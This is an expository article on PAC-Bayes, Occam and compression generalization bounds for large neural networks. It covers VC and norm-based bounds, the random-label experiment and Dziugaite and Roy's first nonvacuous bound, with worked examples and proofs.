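# Nonvacuous PAC-Bayes and compression bounds for large neural networks

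## What does a generalization bound promise, and when is it vacuous?

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a machine-learning model's error on new data, computed from data already in hand. The classical theory dates to 1971 work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and it often gives useful bounds for small models. Large neural networks usually have far more adjustable weights than training examples, and the classical bounds for them are so large that they rule out no possible error rate. Since 2017, two related kinds of bound have done better. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to models drawn at random from a distribution over weights, and compression bounds apply to models that have a short description. These methods first gave informative bounds for small image classifiers, and later for language models with up to 70 billion parameters.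 Researchers disagree about whether these results help explain why networks generalize, and the dispute depends on what exactly a bound guarantees.

### Risk, the gap and the confidence level

Take a model $h$ that maps an input to a prediction, say an image of a handwritten digit to a label. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction. In classification it is usually the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): they all come from one unknown source $\mathcal{D}$, and none influences another. The population risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh example from that source, and its empirical risk is its average loss on a sample of $n$ examples:

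$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big], \qquad \hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalization gap is $R(h) - \hat R(h)$. We can't compute $R(h)$ directly because we don't know $\mathcal{D}$. A generalization bound instead guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, $R(h)$ is at most $\hat R(h)$ plus a penalty we can compute. The user picks $\delta$, often 0.05. With that choice, if we repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, the inequality would fail in at most 5% of the repetitions.

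The guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the training data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the i.i.d. condition a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but they add that the puzzle over deep learning does not depend on it.

### One model, and the hold-out bound

The simplest bound of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, and someone settled on $h$ before seeing the sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

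$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

When $h$ is fixed beforehand, the $n$ losses are independent draws with mean $R(h)$, and an average of $n$ independent bounded draws rarely differs from its mean by much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$. This bound does not depend on the number of weights in $h$, so the penalty is the same for a model with ten weights as for one with ten billion.

The standard way to exploit this is to set some data aside, train on the rest, and evaluate the finished model on the part set aside. The held-out examples had no influence on the model, so relative to them it counts as fixed in advance, and the result is a hold-out bound. (If the same examples also help to choose between several finished models, the condition no longer holds.)

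In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) reduced MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. One of their networks, with a single hidden layer of 600 units, mislabelled 1.8% of 10,000 test images. At $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points, for a bound of 3.0%. Dziugaite and Roy used a Chernoff-type inequality, which is sharper here because rare errors have low variance. It added only about half a point, for a hold-out bound of roughly 2.3%.

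The hold-out bound is the standard for judging any bound computed from training data, and it is hard to beat as a certificate of performance. However, it uses 10,000 images that could have gone into training, and it doesn't explain why the network does well.

### When the data choose the model

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply when the model is chosen using the same sample it is tested on. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training image with its label and guesses at random between the two labels on any other image. On a balanced two-class task, its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is about 50%, however large the sample.

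Less extreme selection can also invalidate the bound. Suppose 1,000 models all guess at random on a two-class problem, and someone tests each on the same 100 images and keeps the best. That model will usually make only about 34 mistakes, by luck. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model would add 12 points and put its population risk below 46%, when the true value is 50%. The inequality would fail this way almost every time.

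The union bound repairs this for a finite class of models. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if the class $\mathcal{H}$ contains $|\mathcal{H}|$ models, one can demand that Hoeffding's inequality fail for each of them with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{H}|$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

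$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at the same time, and it no longer matters how anyone picked the winner. For the 1,000 guessers the penalty rises from 12 to 22 points, which gives 56%, and the guarantee is correct again.

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, but for a neural network it is still large. The 600-unit network has about 471,000 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the class contains up to about $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ models. With the 55,000 training images that Dziugaite and Roy used, the penalty is about 9.7, so the bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with no training errors, this bound falls below 50% only if the network has fewer than about 1,240 such weights.

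### What counts as vacuous

A bound on error is vacuous when it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing. If the classes are equally common, that rate is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Some papers use a looser definition and call a bound nonvacuous if it is below 1, the largest value the loss can take. The difference matters for some of the results below.

Language models need a different threshold. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and its loss in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\log_2 V$ at every step. For 50,000 tokens that is about 15.6 bits, so a bound on the average next-token loss is vacuous at 15.6 bits or above. The loss can also be arbitrarily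 large, because a model can give the true token a probability near zero. Hoeffding's inequality requires losses in a finite range, so it does not apply to next-token loss unless the model's predictions are modified.

### Counting what a class can fit

The union bound needs a finite class, but the weights of a network are in principle real numbers, so the class is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of models with a measure of the labellings the models can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving the points one of two labels, some model in the class reproduces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

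As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a class of models has a finite VC dimension exactly when it has uniform convergence, meaning that on a large enough sample, whatever the source of the data, every model in the class has an empirical risk close to its population risk. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the penalty is $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the sample size, so the bound is informative only when the sample is much larger than the VC dimension.

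Dziugaite and Roy list the tightest known upper bounds on the VC dimension for six networks they trained on the 55,000 images. The last column adds their half-point margin to the test error.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper bound on VC dimension | Test error | Hold-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 26 million | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 1 × 1200 | 943,000 | 56 million | 1.8% | 2.3% |
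| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2 × 1200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The smallest entry in the third column is more than 450 times the number of training images. These entries are upper bounds, so they don't rule out a modest VC dimension. Dziugaite and Roy provide a lower bound, noting that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of weights. A guarantee of this kind therefore needs roughly as many examples as weights. On MNIST, 72 units in the first hidden layer are already too many, since connecting them to 784 input pixels takes 56,448 weights.

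### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

The number of weights may be the wrong thing to measure. A large network whose weights are all tiny computes a function that changes little as its input changes, and norm-based bounds try to use this. Many of them rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. To compute it, one gives every training input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the model in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averages the agreement over many random labellings. A value near 1 means that the class can fit almost any labelling, and a value near 0 means that it can hardly fit noise. Limiting the size of the weights lowers the complexity, so the bound for a trained network depends on the size of its weights.

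Dziugaite and Roy tested a leading bound of this type on a 600-unit network. It uses the path norm, which sums the products of absolute weights along every path from input to output. Ordinary random initialization made the bound vacuous before training began, so they shrank the initial weights by a factor of 400. The path norm then grew so fast that the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen appreciably below chance. This happened even though they had favored the bound slightly by tuning one of its constants on the data without correcting for that choice. Only a very heavy penalty on large path norms during training kept the bound below 1, and then the training error stayed at roughly 20% or 30% and the bound still guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. They noted that better bounds of the same type might exist.

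Depth makes the problem worse because many norm-based bounds multiply together the spectral norms of all layers, as Nong and Ledent (2026) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.5, the product exceeds 3,000.

Work on norm-based bounds has continued, but only some of it reports values that can be compared with a test error. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, describe their bounds as "almost non-vacuous" on simple classification problems. Nong and Ledent evaluate theirs on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but they drop the logarithmic terms, so the plotted values are useful for comparing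 formulas but are not guarantees. They concede that the bounds "remain vacuous at realistic scale" for large and deep networks. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, argue for tighter bounds by comparing formulas, and the outline of their paper lists no experiments. A brief survey in *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that some norm-based bounds correlate negatively with actual generalization, and that others contain universal constants that nobody can compute.

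The best recent example is Lei and Xie (2026), *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. Their bound depends on how far the hidden weights have moved from their random starting point instead of how large they are, and it includes every constant. For networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, it stays below 1 even with about 200 million weights and 13,007 images. The earlier bounds they compare it with do not stay below 1 in all settings. This is a real improvement on the 2017 path-norm result, but Lei and Xie claim only that their values are below 1. Their bound limits the generalization gap, so a bound on the test error must also include the empirical risk. That total must be below about 0.5 to beat guessing, because the two digits are about equally common.

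### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), published a year before Dziugaite and Roy's work, showed that tighter constants would not remove all of this difficulty. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained each of several standard image classifiers twice, once on the true data and once on a copy with every label replaced at random, keeping the architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings the same.

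On CIFAR-10 a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted the 50,000 training images perfectly in both cases. Trained on true labels, without data augmentation or weight decay, it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Trained on random labels it managed 9.78%, which is what guessing gives with ten classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the reason: random training labels have no statistical relationship to the test labels, so there is nothing to learn. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, and still about 90% with the usual regularizers switched on. (There was an exception: AlexNet,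 an older network, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when the authors used weight decay.)

Suppose a theorem's penalty depends only on the model class, the sample size and $\delta$, and holds for every source of data. It must then hold for CIFAR-10 images with random labels, where the generalization gap is about 90 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least about 0.9. The penalty is the same with the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. Tightening the constants cannot fix this, because none of the penalty's inputs differ between the two cases.

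VC bounds have this form. So do Rademacher bounds for the whole class, since a class that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity near 1. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) draws the same conclusion about both. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes. Zhang and colleagues extend the point to this measure because it also does not depend on the label distribution.

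The argument does not apply to a penalty that depends on the particular trained network or on the labels. The two Inception networks had the same architecture but ended training with different weights, and some property of those weights might be small in one network and large in the other. Norm-based bounds are attempts to find such a property in the size of the weights. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a further problem for some of these attempts, arguing that uniform convergence can fail even over only the models that gradient descent reaches. Another option is to return to the union bound but give some models a larger share of $\delta$ than others, provided that the shares are fixed before anyone sees the data.

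## How do a prior and a code length turn into a guarantee?

The union bound for a finite class splits $\delta$ evenly, so each of the $|\mathcal{H}|$ models gets a failure probability of $\delta/|\mathcal{H}|$, but the proof also allows an uneven split. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) treats $\delta$ as a "confidence budget". The user chooses a total probability of failure, then gives some models larger shares of it, which makes their penalties smaller. The resulting inequality is the Occam bound, which Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) traces to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues.

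### Sharing out the failure probability

The prior assigns a weight $P(h) \ge 0$ to every model $h$ in a finite or countable class, and the weights add up to at most 1. It must be chosen before looking at the sample. Of the total allowed failure probability $\delta$, model $h$ is allotted $\delta P(h)$.

Let the losses lie in an interval of width $\Delta$, so that $\Delta = 1$ for the 0–1 loss. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the empirical risk understates the population risk by $t$ or more:

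$$\Pr\big[R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge t\big] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solve for $t$. Each model then has its own margin,

$$t(h) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and its gap reaches that margin with probability at most $\delta P(h)$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any model at all is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

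$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at the same time. The trained model is one of the models in the class, so the inequality covers it no matter how the training procedure picked it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove the bound in this form because their losses span a range much wider than 1, and $\Delta$ multiplies the whole penalty.

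If every model gets the weight $1/|\mathcal{H}|$, the first term under the root is $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$, as in the even split. An uneven split can greatly reduce one model's penalty while raising the others' only slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 guessers and 100 images, the even split gave a penalty of 22.3 percentage points. If one favourite gets half the total weight and the remaining 999 share the other half equally, the favourite's penalty falls to 13.6 points. The others' penalty rises only to 23.0, because halving a model's weight adds only $\ln 2$ to the numerator.

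Langford shows that a bound substantially tighter than a sharp version of the Occam bound must use more information about the problem than the sample size, $\delta$, the prior weight and the number of training errors. For any values of these, he constructs a learning problem on which the sharp version fails with probability at least $\delta - \delta^2$, close to the maximum of $\delta$ that the guarantee allows.

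### Codes as priors

The usual way to choose prior weights for complicated models is to give each model its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. This is called a prefix code, and a reader can tell where each string ends without a separator. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 are an example.

Kraft's inequality states that the string lengths $\ell(h)$ of any prefix code satisfy

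$$\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)} \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The chance that the first $\ell$ bits spell out a particular string of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. No string is the start of another, so a run of tosses can begin with at most one of them, and the chances add up to at most 1.

The weights $P(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$ therefore meet the Occam bound's only numerical condition on a prior, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $\ell(h)\ln 2$, so each bit of description adds about 0.69 to the numerator. Conversely, given a prior, one can build a prefix code that uses about $\log_2(1/P(h))$ bits to describe $h$.

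Seldin works through an example with binary decision trees. There are $2^{2^d}$ trees of depth $d$, because each has $2^d$ leaves and each leaf has two possible labels. His prior gives depth $d$ a total weight of $2^{-(d+1)}$, split evenly among the trees of that depth, so each tree has a code length of $2^d + d + 1$ bits. On 60,000 examples with $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 1.6 percentage points at depth 5, 7.7 at depth 10 and 43.5 at depth 15, which makes the depth-15 bound nearly useless on a two-class task.

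A code can also identify a model by listing the option the learning algorithm picked at each step ("second, third, first"). Langford applied such a bound to decision trees on a range of small standard datasets. The bound was nonvacuous on all of them, and on some of the smaller ones it was tighter than a hold-out bound that set aside 20% of the data. Occam bounds computed from training data were therefore useful for decision trees long before anyone obtained a nonvacuous one for a large network.

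### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Different codes favour different models, which raises the question of whether some code is best overall. Kolmogorov complexity is the theoretical answer. Fix a programming language; then $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $h$. The bounds use the prefix version, in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that Kraft's inequality applies. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) define the corresponding prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, as

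$$P(h) = \frac{2^{-K(h)}}{Z},$$

where $Z \le 1$ makes the weights add up to 1. Since $Z$ is at most 1, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $K(h)\ln 2$.

Nobody can compute $K$ in general. If a program could, then a short program could search for the first object whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print it, and that short program would itself be a description of the object in far fewer than a million bits. An upper bound is enough, however, because overstating the complexity only loosens the guarantee. Any compressed file that reproduces the model supplies one. If the compressed size is $C$ bits, then

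$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C\ln 2 + 2\ln C.$$

The second term covers the bits needed to mark where the file ends. If $C = 8{,}000$, writing $C$ in binary takes 13 digits, so one can write 12 zeros, then those 13 digits, then the file. The decoder uses the zeros to find the length of the number, and the number to find the length of the file. This takes 25 bits, slightly fewer than the 26 that $2\ln C$ allows for.

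Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but a 10,000-bit translator would more than double the code length of an 8,000-bit model. The inequality with $C$ leaves out the decompression program and the network's architecture. This is valid only if both were chosen without using the data, so that the prior can depend on them. Any choice that uses the data must be encoded in the file. If a researcher tries eight compressor settings and keeps the best, the file needs three more bits to record which one.

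The Solomonoff prior is not essential to these calculations. The value of the bound comes from $C$, and using the practical code itself as the prior would give the same value without Kolmogorov complexity.

### An 8,000-bit model

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 60,000 training examples and compresses to 8,000 bits. That is 1,000 bytes, enough for 2,000 weights at 4 bits each. With $\delta = 0.05$ the numerator is

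$$8000\ln 2 + 2\ln 8000 + \ln 20 \approx 5545.2 + 18.0 + 3.0 = 5566.1.$$

Dividing by 120,000 and taking the square root gives 0.215, so the Occam bound guarantees a population risk of at most 21.5%. Almost all of the penalty comes from the 8,000 bits, so lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million would hardly change the bound.

We can do much better with the same information. If a model's population risk is $p$, the probability that it makes no errors on $n$ independent examples is exactly $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to the model's share $\delta P(h)$, which is $e^{-5566.1}$ here, gives

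$$p = 1 - e^{-5566.1/60000} \approx 8.9\%.$$

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it uses the same margin for every population risk. The number of errors varies most when the risk is 50%, and the margin has to be wide enough for that case, even though the number varies much less when the risk is low. The probability that a model with a true error rate of 21.5% makes no mistakes on 60,000 examples is about $e^{-14{,}550}$, far smaller than the budget requires.

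The Chernoff bound extends this to models that make some errors. It uses the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability $q$ and one with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With the same shares as before, the Occam bound becomes

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big) \le \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

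whenever $R(h)$ is above $\hat R(h)$. The unknown $R(h)$ is now inside a function, so to get a bound we must invert it: the answer is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\,\|\,p)$ stays within the right-hand side. There is no simple formula, but above $q$ the divergence grows steadily with $p$, so a computer can home in on the answer. Dziugaite and Roy use Newton's method. By hand, take a training error of 5% and the right-hand side from the example, 0.0928. Trying $p = 10\%$ gives 0.017, which is too small, and $p = 20\%$ gives 0.094, which is slightly too large. The search ends at 19.9%.

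The square-root form follows from the kl form by the inequality $2(q-p)^2 \le \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$, so it is never tighter. For the 8,000-bit model, the two forms compare as follows.

| Training error | Square-root bound | kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.5% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 41.5% | 40.1% |

Near zero error, the kl penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but at 20% error this advantage has almost gone. The looser square-root bound is still useful for training procedures that minimize the bound, because they need a gradient. Dziugaite and Roy note that once the square-root bound exceeds 1, the inverted kl is flat, while the square root still has a useful derivative.

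The kl form also explains what happens in the random-label experiment, where 50,000 images get labels drawn at random from ten classes. Any fixed model matches all the labels with probability $10^{-50{,}000}$, so whatever the prior, the expected total weight of the models that fit perfectly is at most $10^{-50{,}000}$. A network that memorizes the labels will almost certainly have a prior weight of about that size or less. The zero-error formula then gives an error bound of 90% or higher, and 90% is the error rate of guessing. The penalty rises with the length of the description, and no code fixed in advance can give a short description to a network that has memorized random labels. The same network trained on true labels might have a much shorter description.

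### From one model to a distribution over models

The Occam bound requires the trained model to have positive prior probability. If a network's weights are real numbers and the prior is continuous, such as a Gaussian, then every individual setting of the weights has probability zero and the penalty is infinite. One solution is to round the weights. Another is to use a PAC-Bayes bound, which bounds the average risk of models drawn from a distribution.

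John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson took a first step in 1997 with a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits David McAllester with the first PAC-Bayes bounds. He published the conference paper *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* in 1998, and explained in the journal version (McAllester, 1999) that he wanted algorithms that could use an informative prior, as Bayesian ones do, with a guarantee that still holds for every source of i.i.d. data. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) dealt with averages over many models.

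Let $Q$ be any distribution over models, chosen after seeing the data. This is the posterior. For a neural network, drawing fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction gives a stochastic network, with population risk $R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]$ and empirical risk $\hat R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]$. The penalty depends on the KL divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

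In McAllester's form, for losses between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the square root with the kl function. Langford later gave this version for the 0–1 loss:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln((n+1)/\delta)}{n},$$

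and one inverts it exactly as before. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the Occam bound returns with an extra $\ln(n+1)$. For the 8,000-bit model that raises the result from 8.86% to 8.88%.

A spread-out posterior can make the penalty much smaller. Suppose the prior is uniform over 1,024 models and 256 of them fit the data equally well. Naming one of them takes 10 bits, but a posterior that is uniform over all 256 has a KL divergence of only $\ln 4$ nats, or 2 bits. Lotfi and colleagues explain the saving in terms of codes. If any of the 256 models will do, the choice of which one to send can carry 8 bits of another message, and we get those bits back. However, the guarantee now covers the stochastic predictor, and any single draw from $Q$ could be worse than the average.

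### Why the theorem holds

The union bound can't cover uncountably many posteriors, so the proof uses a change of measure, which converts an average over $Q$ into an average over $P$. Langford's short proof, slightly rearranged, has four steps.

First, for any function $f$ of the model and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[f(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

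Multiplying each prior weight by $e^{f(h)}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives a new distribution. The KL divergence of $Q$ from this distribution can't be negative, and writing that out gives the inequality.

Second, choose $f(h) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h))$ and consider one fixed model. Its number of errors $k$ follows a binomial distribution. Averaging $e^{f(h)}$ over all possible samples makes the unknown $R(h)$ cancel, leaving

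$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is itself a binomial probability, so it is at most 1, and the sum is at most $n+1$.

Third, we average $e^{f(h)}$ over models drawn from $P$. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, we can swap the averages over models and samples, so $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}[e^{f(h)}]$ has an expected value of at most $n+1$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its expected value with probability at most $\delta$, so this average is at most $(n+1)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

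Substituting this into the first inequality and dividing by $n$ bounds the average of $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h))$ over $Q$. Since kl is convex, its value at the two average risks is at most this average, which gives the theorem.

The inequality we get from Markov's inequality depends on the prior and the sample, but not on $Q$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including one found by minimizing the bound.

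### Catoni's version

Neither form makes it easy to find the best $Q$, because the KL divergence sits inside a square root or an implicit equation. Olivier Catoni's 2007 work led to bounds that are linear in both quantities. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, derives a simple one. For losses between 0 and $\Delta$ and any $\lambda > 1/2$ chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

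$$R(Q) \le \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\left(\hat R(Q) + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\right).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the posterior that minimizes the right-hand side has a formula,

$$Q_\lambda(h) \propto P(h)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\hat R(h)}{\lambda\Delta}\right),$$

known as the Gibbs posterior. It multiplies each model's prior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with its training loss. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the data and $\lambda\Delta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. Here it comes out of minimizing a bound, and nobody had to assume that the prior describes the world.

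To try several values of $\lambda$, the user fixes a list of $k$ values in advance and replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(k/\delta)$. A short list is enough, since capping $\lambda$ at 10 raises the bound by a factor of at most 20/19. For the 8,000-bit model, treated as a one-model posterior, the bound is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it is 18.6%, between the square-root and kl values. Catoni's original inequality is tighter than this simple version, and Lotfi and colleagues use it for their image classifiers.

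### The prior does not have to be right

All of these results hold for every posterior and for every prior chosen without using the data. McAllester stresses that the theory assumes no relationship between the learner's preferences among rules and the distribution that generates the data. A badly wrong prior can make the stated probabilities wrong in ordinary Bayesian inference, but in a PAC-Bayes bound it makes the KL divergence large, so the bound is loose but still valid. With 60,000 examples, a prior that gives the trained model a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ yields an upper bound of 240% on its error rate, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

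Choosing the prior after looking at the sample invalidates the bound. If someone trained a model and then gave it a prior weight of 1, the penalty in the bound would be only $\ln(1/\delta)$. This would repeat the mistake of reporting the luckiest of 1,000 guessers as if it were the only one. Langford describes the correct order as a protocol between a learner and a sceptical verifier, in which the learner commits to a prior before the examples arrive and chooses a posterior afterwards. A prior can be fitted on one part of the data if the bound uses only the rest. It is also valid to compute the bound under two priors and report the smaller result, as long as each gets half of $\delta$.

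Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that learning theory can justify trading fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, because a learner needs some such preference if training error is to be a reliable guide to true error. He works with VC theory, where simplicity is a property of a class of models rather than of a code for one model. He also warns that even if training error will probably be close to true error, judged before sampling, it does not follow that a particular model with low training error probably has low true error. That conclusion requires a further step of statistical reasoning, though he is willing to accept guarantees of this kind as a justification.

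For a large network, keeping the KL divergence small is harder than making the bound valid. Suppose each of the 471,000 weights in the 600-unit MNIST network has an independent Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. If a weight's posterior is still centred on the prior mean after training but has narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.01, that weight adds 4.1 nats to the KL divergence. To match the 8,000-bit model on 60,000 examples, all the weights together can add only about 5,560 nats, or 0.012 each. A weight adds that much if its standard deviation narrows only from 1 to about 0.89. Unless the network tolerates almost as much noise in nearly every weight after training as the prior gave it, the bound is much worse than 8.9%.

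## How was the first nonvacuous bound for a modern network obtained?

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy found that networks trained on MNIST can tolerate a lot of noise in their weights. For the 600-unit network, the KL divergence was only about 0.011 nats per weight. They built on two earlier projects that added noise to the weights of much smaller networks.

### Noisy weights before 2017

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, argued that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs it has to learn. They limited the information by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusting the noise level during training. More noise reduces the information in each weight but increases the expected error. They trained the network to minimize the squared error under this noise plus the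 KL divergence between a posterior and a prior over the weights.

This KL divergence is also a code length, by the same argument that showed a sender can recover 8 bits when 256 models are equally good. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace that argument to Wallace in 1990. Hinton and van Camp trained networks with hundreds of inputs and four hidden units on a few hundred examples, and did not compute a generalization bound.

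In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed a nonvacuous bound for a neural network in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They bound the average error of a distribution over networks, not the error of the trained network itself, hence the title. They first train a network as usual. For each weight in turn, they then search for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowers training accuracy by a set target, 1 or 5 percentage points, while all the other weights stay fixed. Adding noise to all the weights at once does more damage, so they scale every noise level by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy is back at the target. Unimportant weights end up with a large variance and add little to the KL divergence from the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero.

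They tried this on networks with two hidden units, using 100 examples of an artificial problem and 200 examples from ADULT, a census dataset. The bounds were two to three orders of magnitude below the best one they knew of for a deterministic network, although they had to guess an unknown constant in that one. They counted any bound below 1 as nontrivial. The noise reduced accuracy less than they had allowed for. On ADULT, it lowered training accuracy by one point but typically lowered accuracy on new data by only half a point.

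Testing weights one at a time to find how much noise they can tolerate does not work for large networks. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, changing any one of them usually has a negligible effect on the training error, so separate tests reveal little about how much noise the weights can tolerate together.

### Optimizing the bound directly

Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to set all the noise levels at once. They first trained each network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 20 passes through the 55,000 two-class MNIST images, which brought the training error to 0.2% or less. They used the remaining steps only to compute the bound.

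The prior is a Gaussian with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight, centred at $w^0$, the random weights from which training started. This choice is valid because those weights don't depend on the data. If the prior were instead centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (roughly its value at the start of the optimization), the random starting weights of the 600-unit network would alone add about 118,000 nats to the KL divergence, unless the optimizer shrank them.

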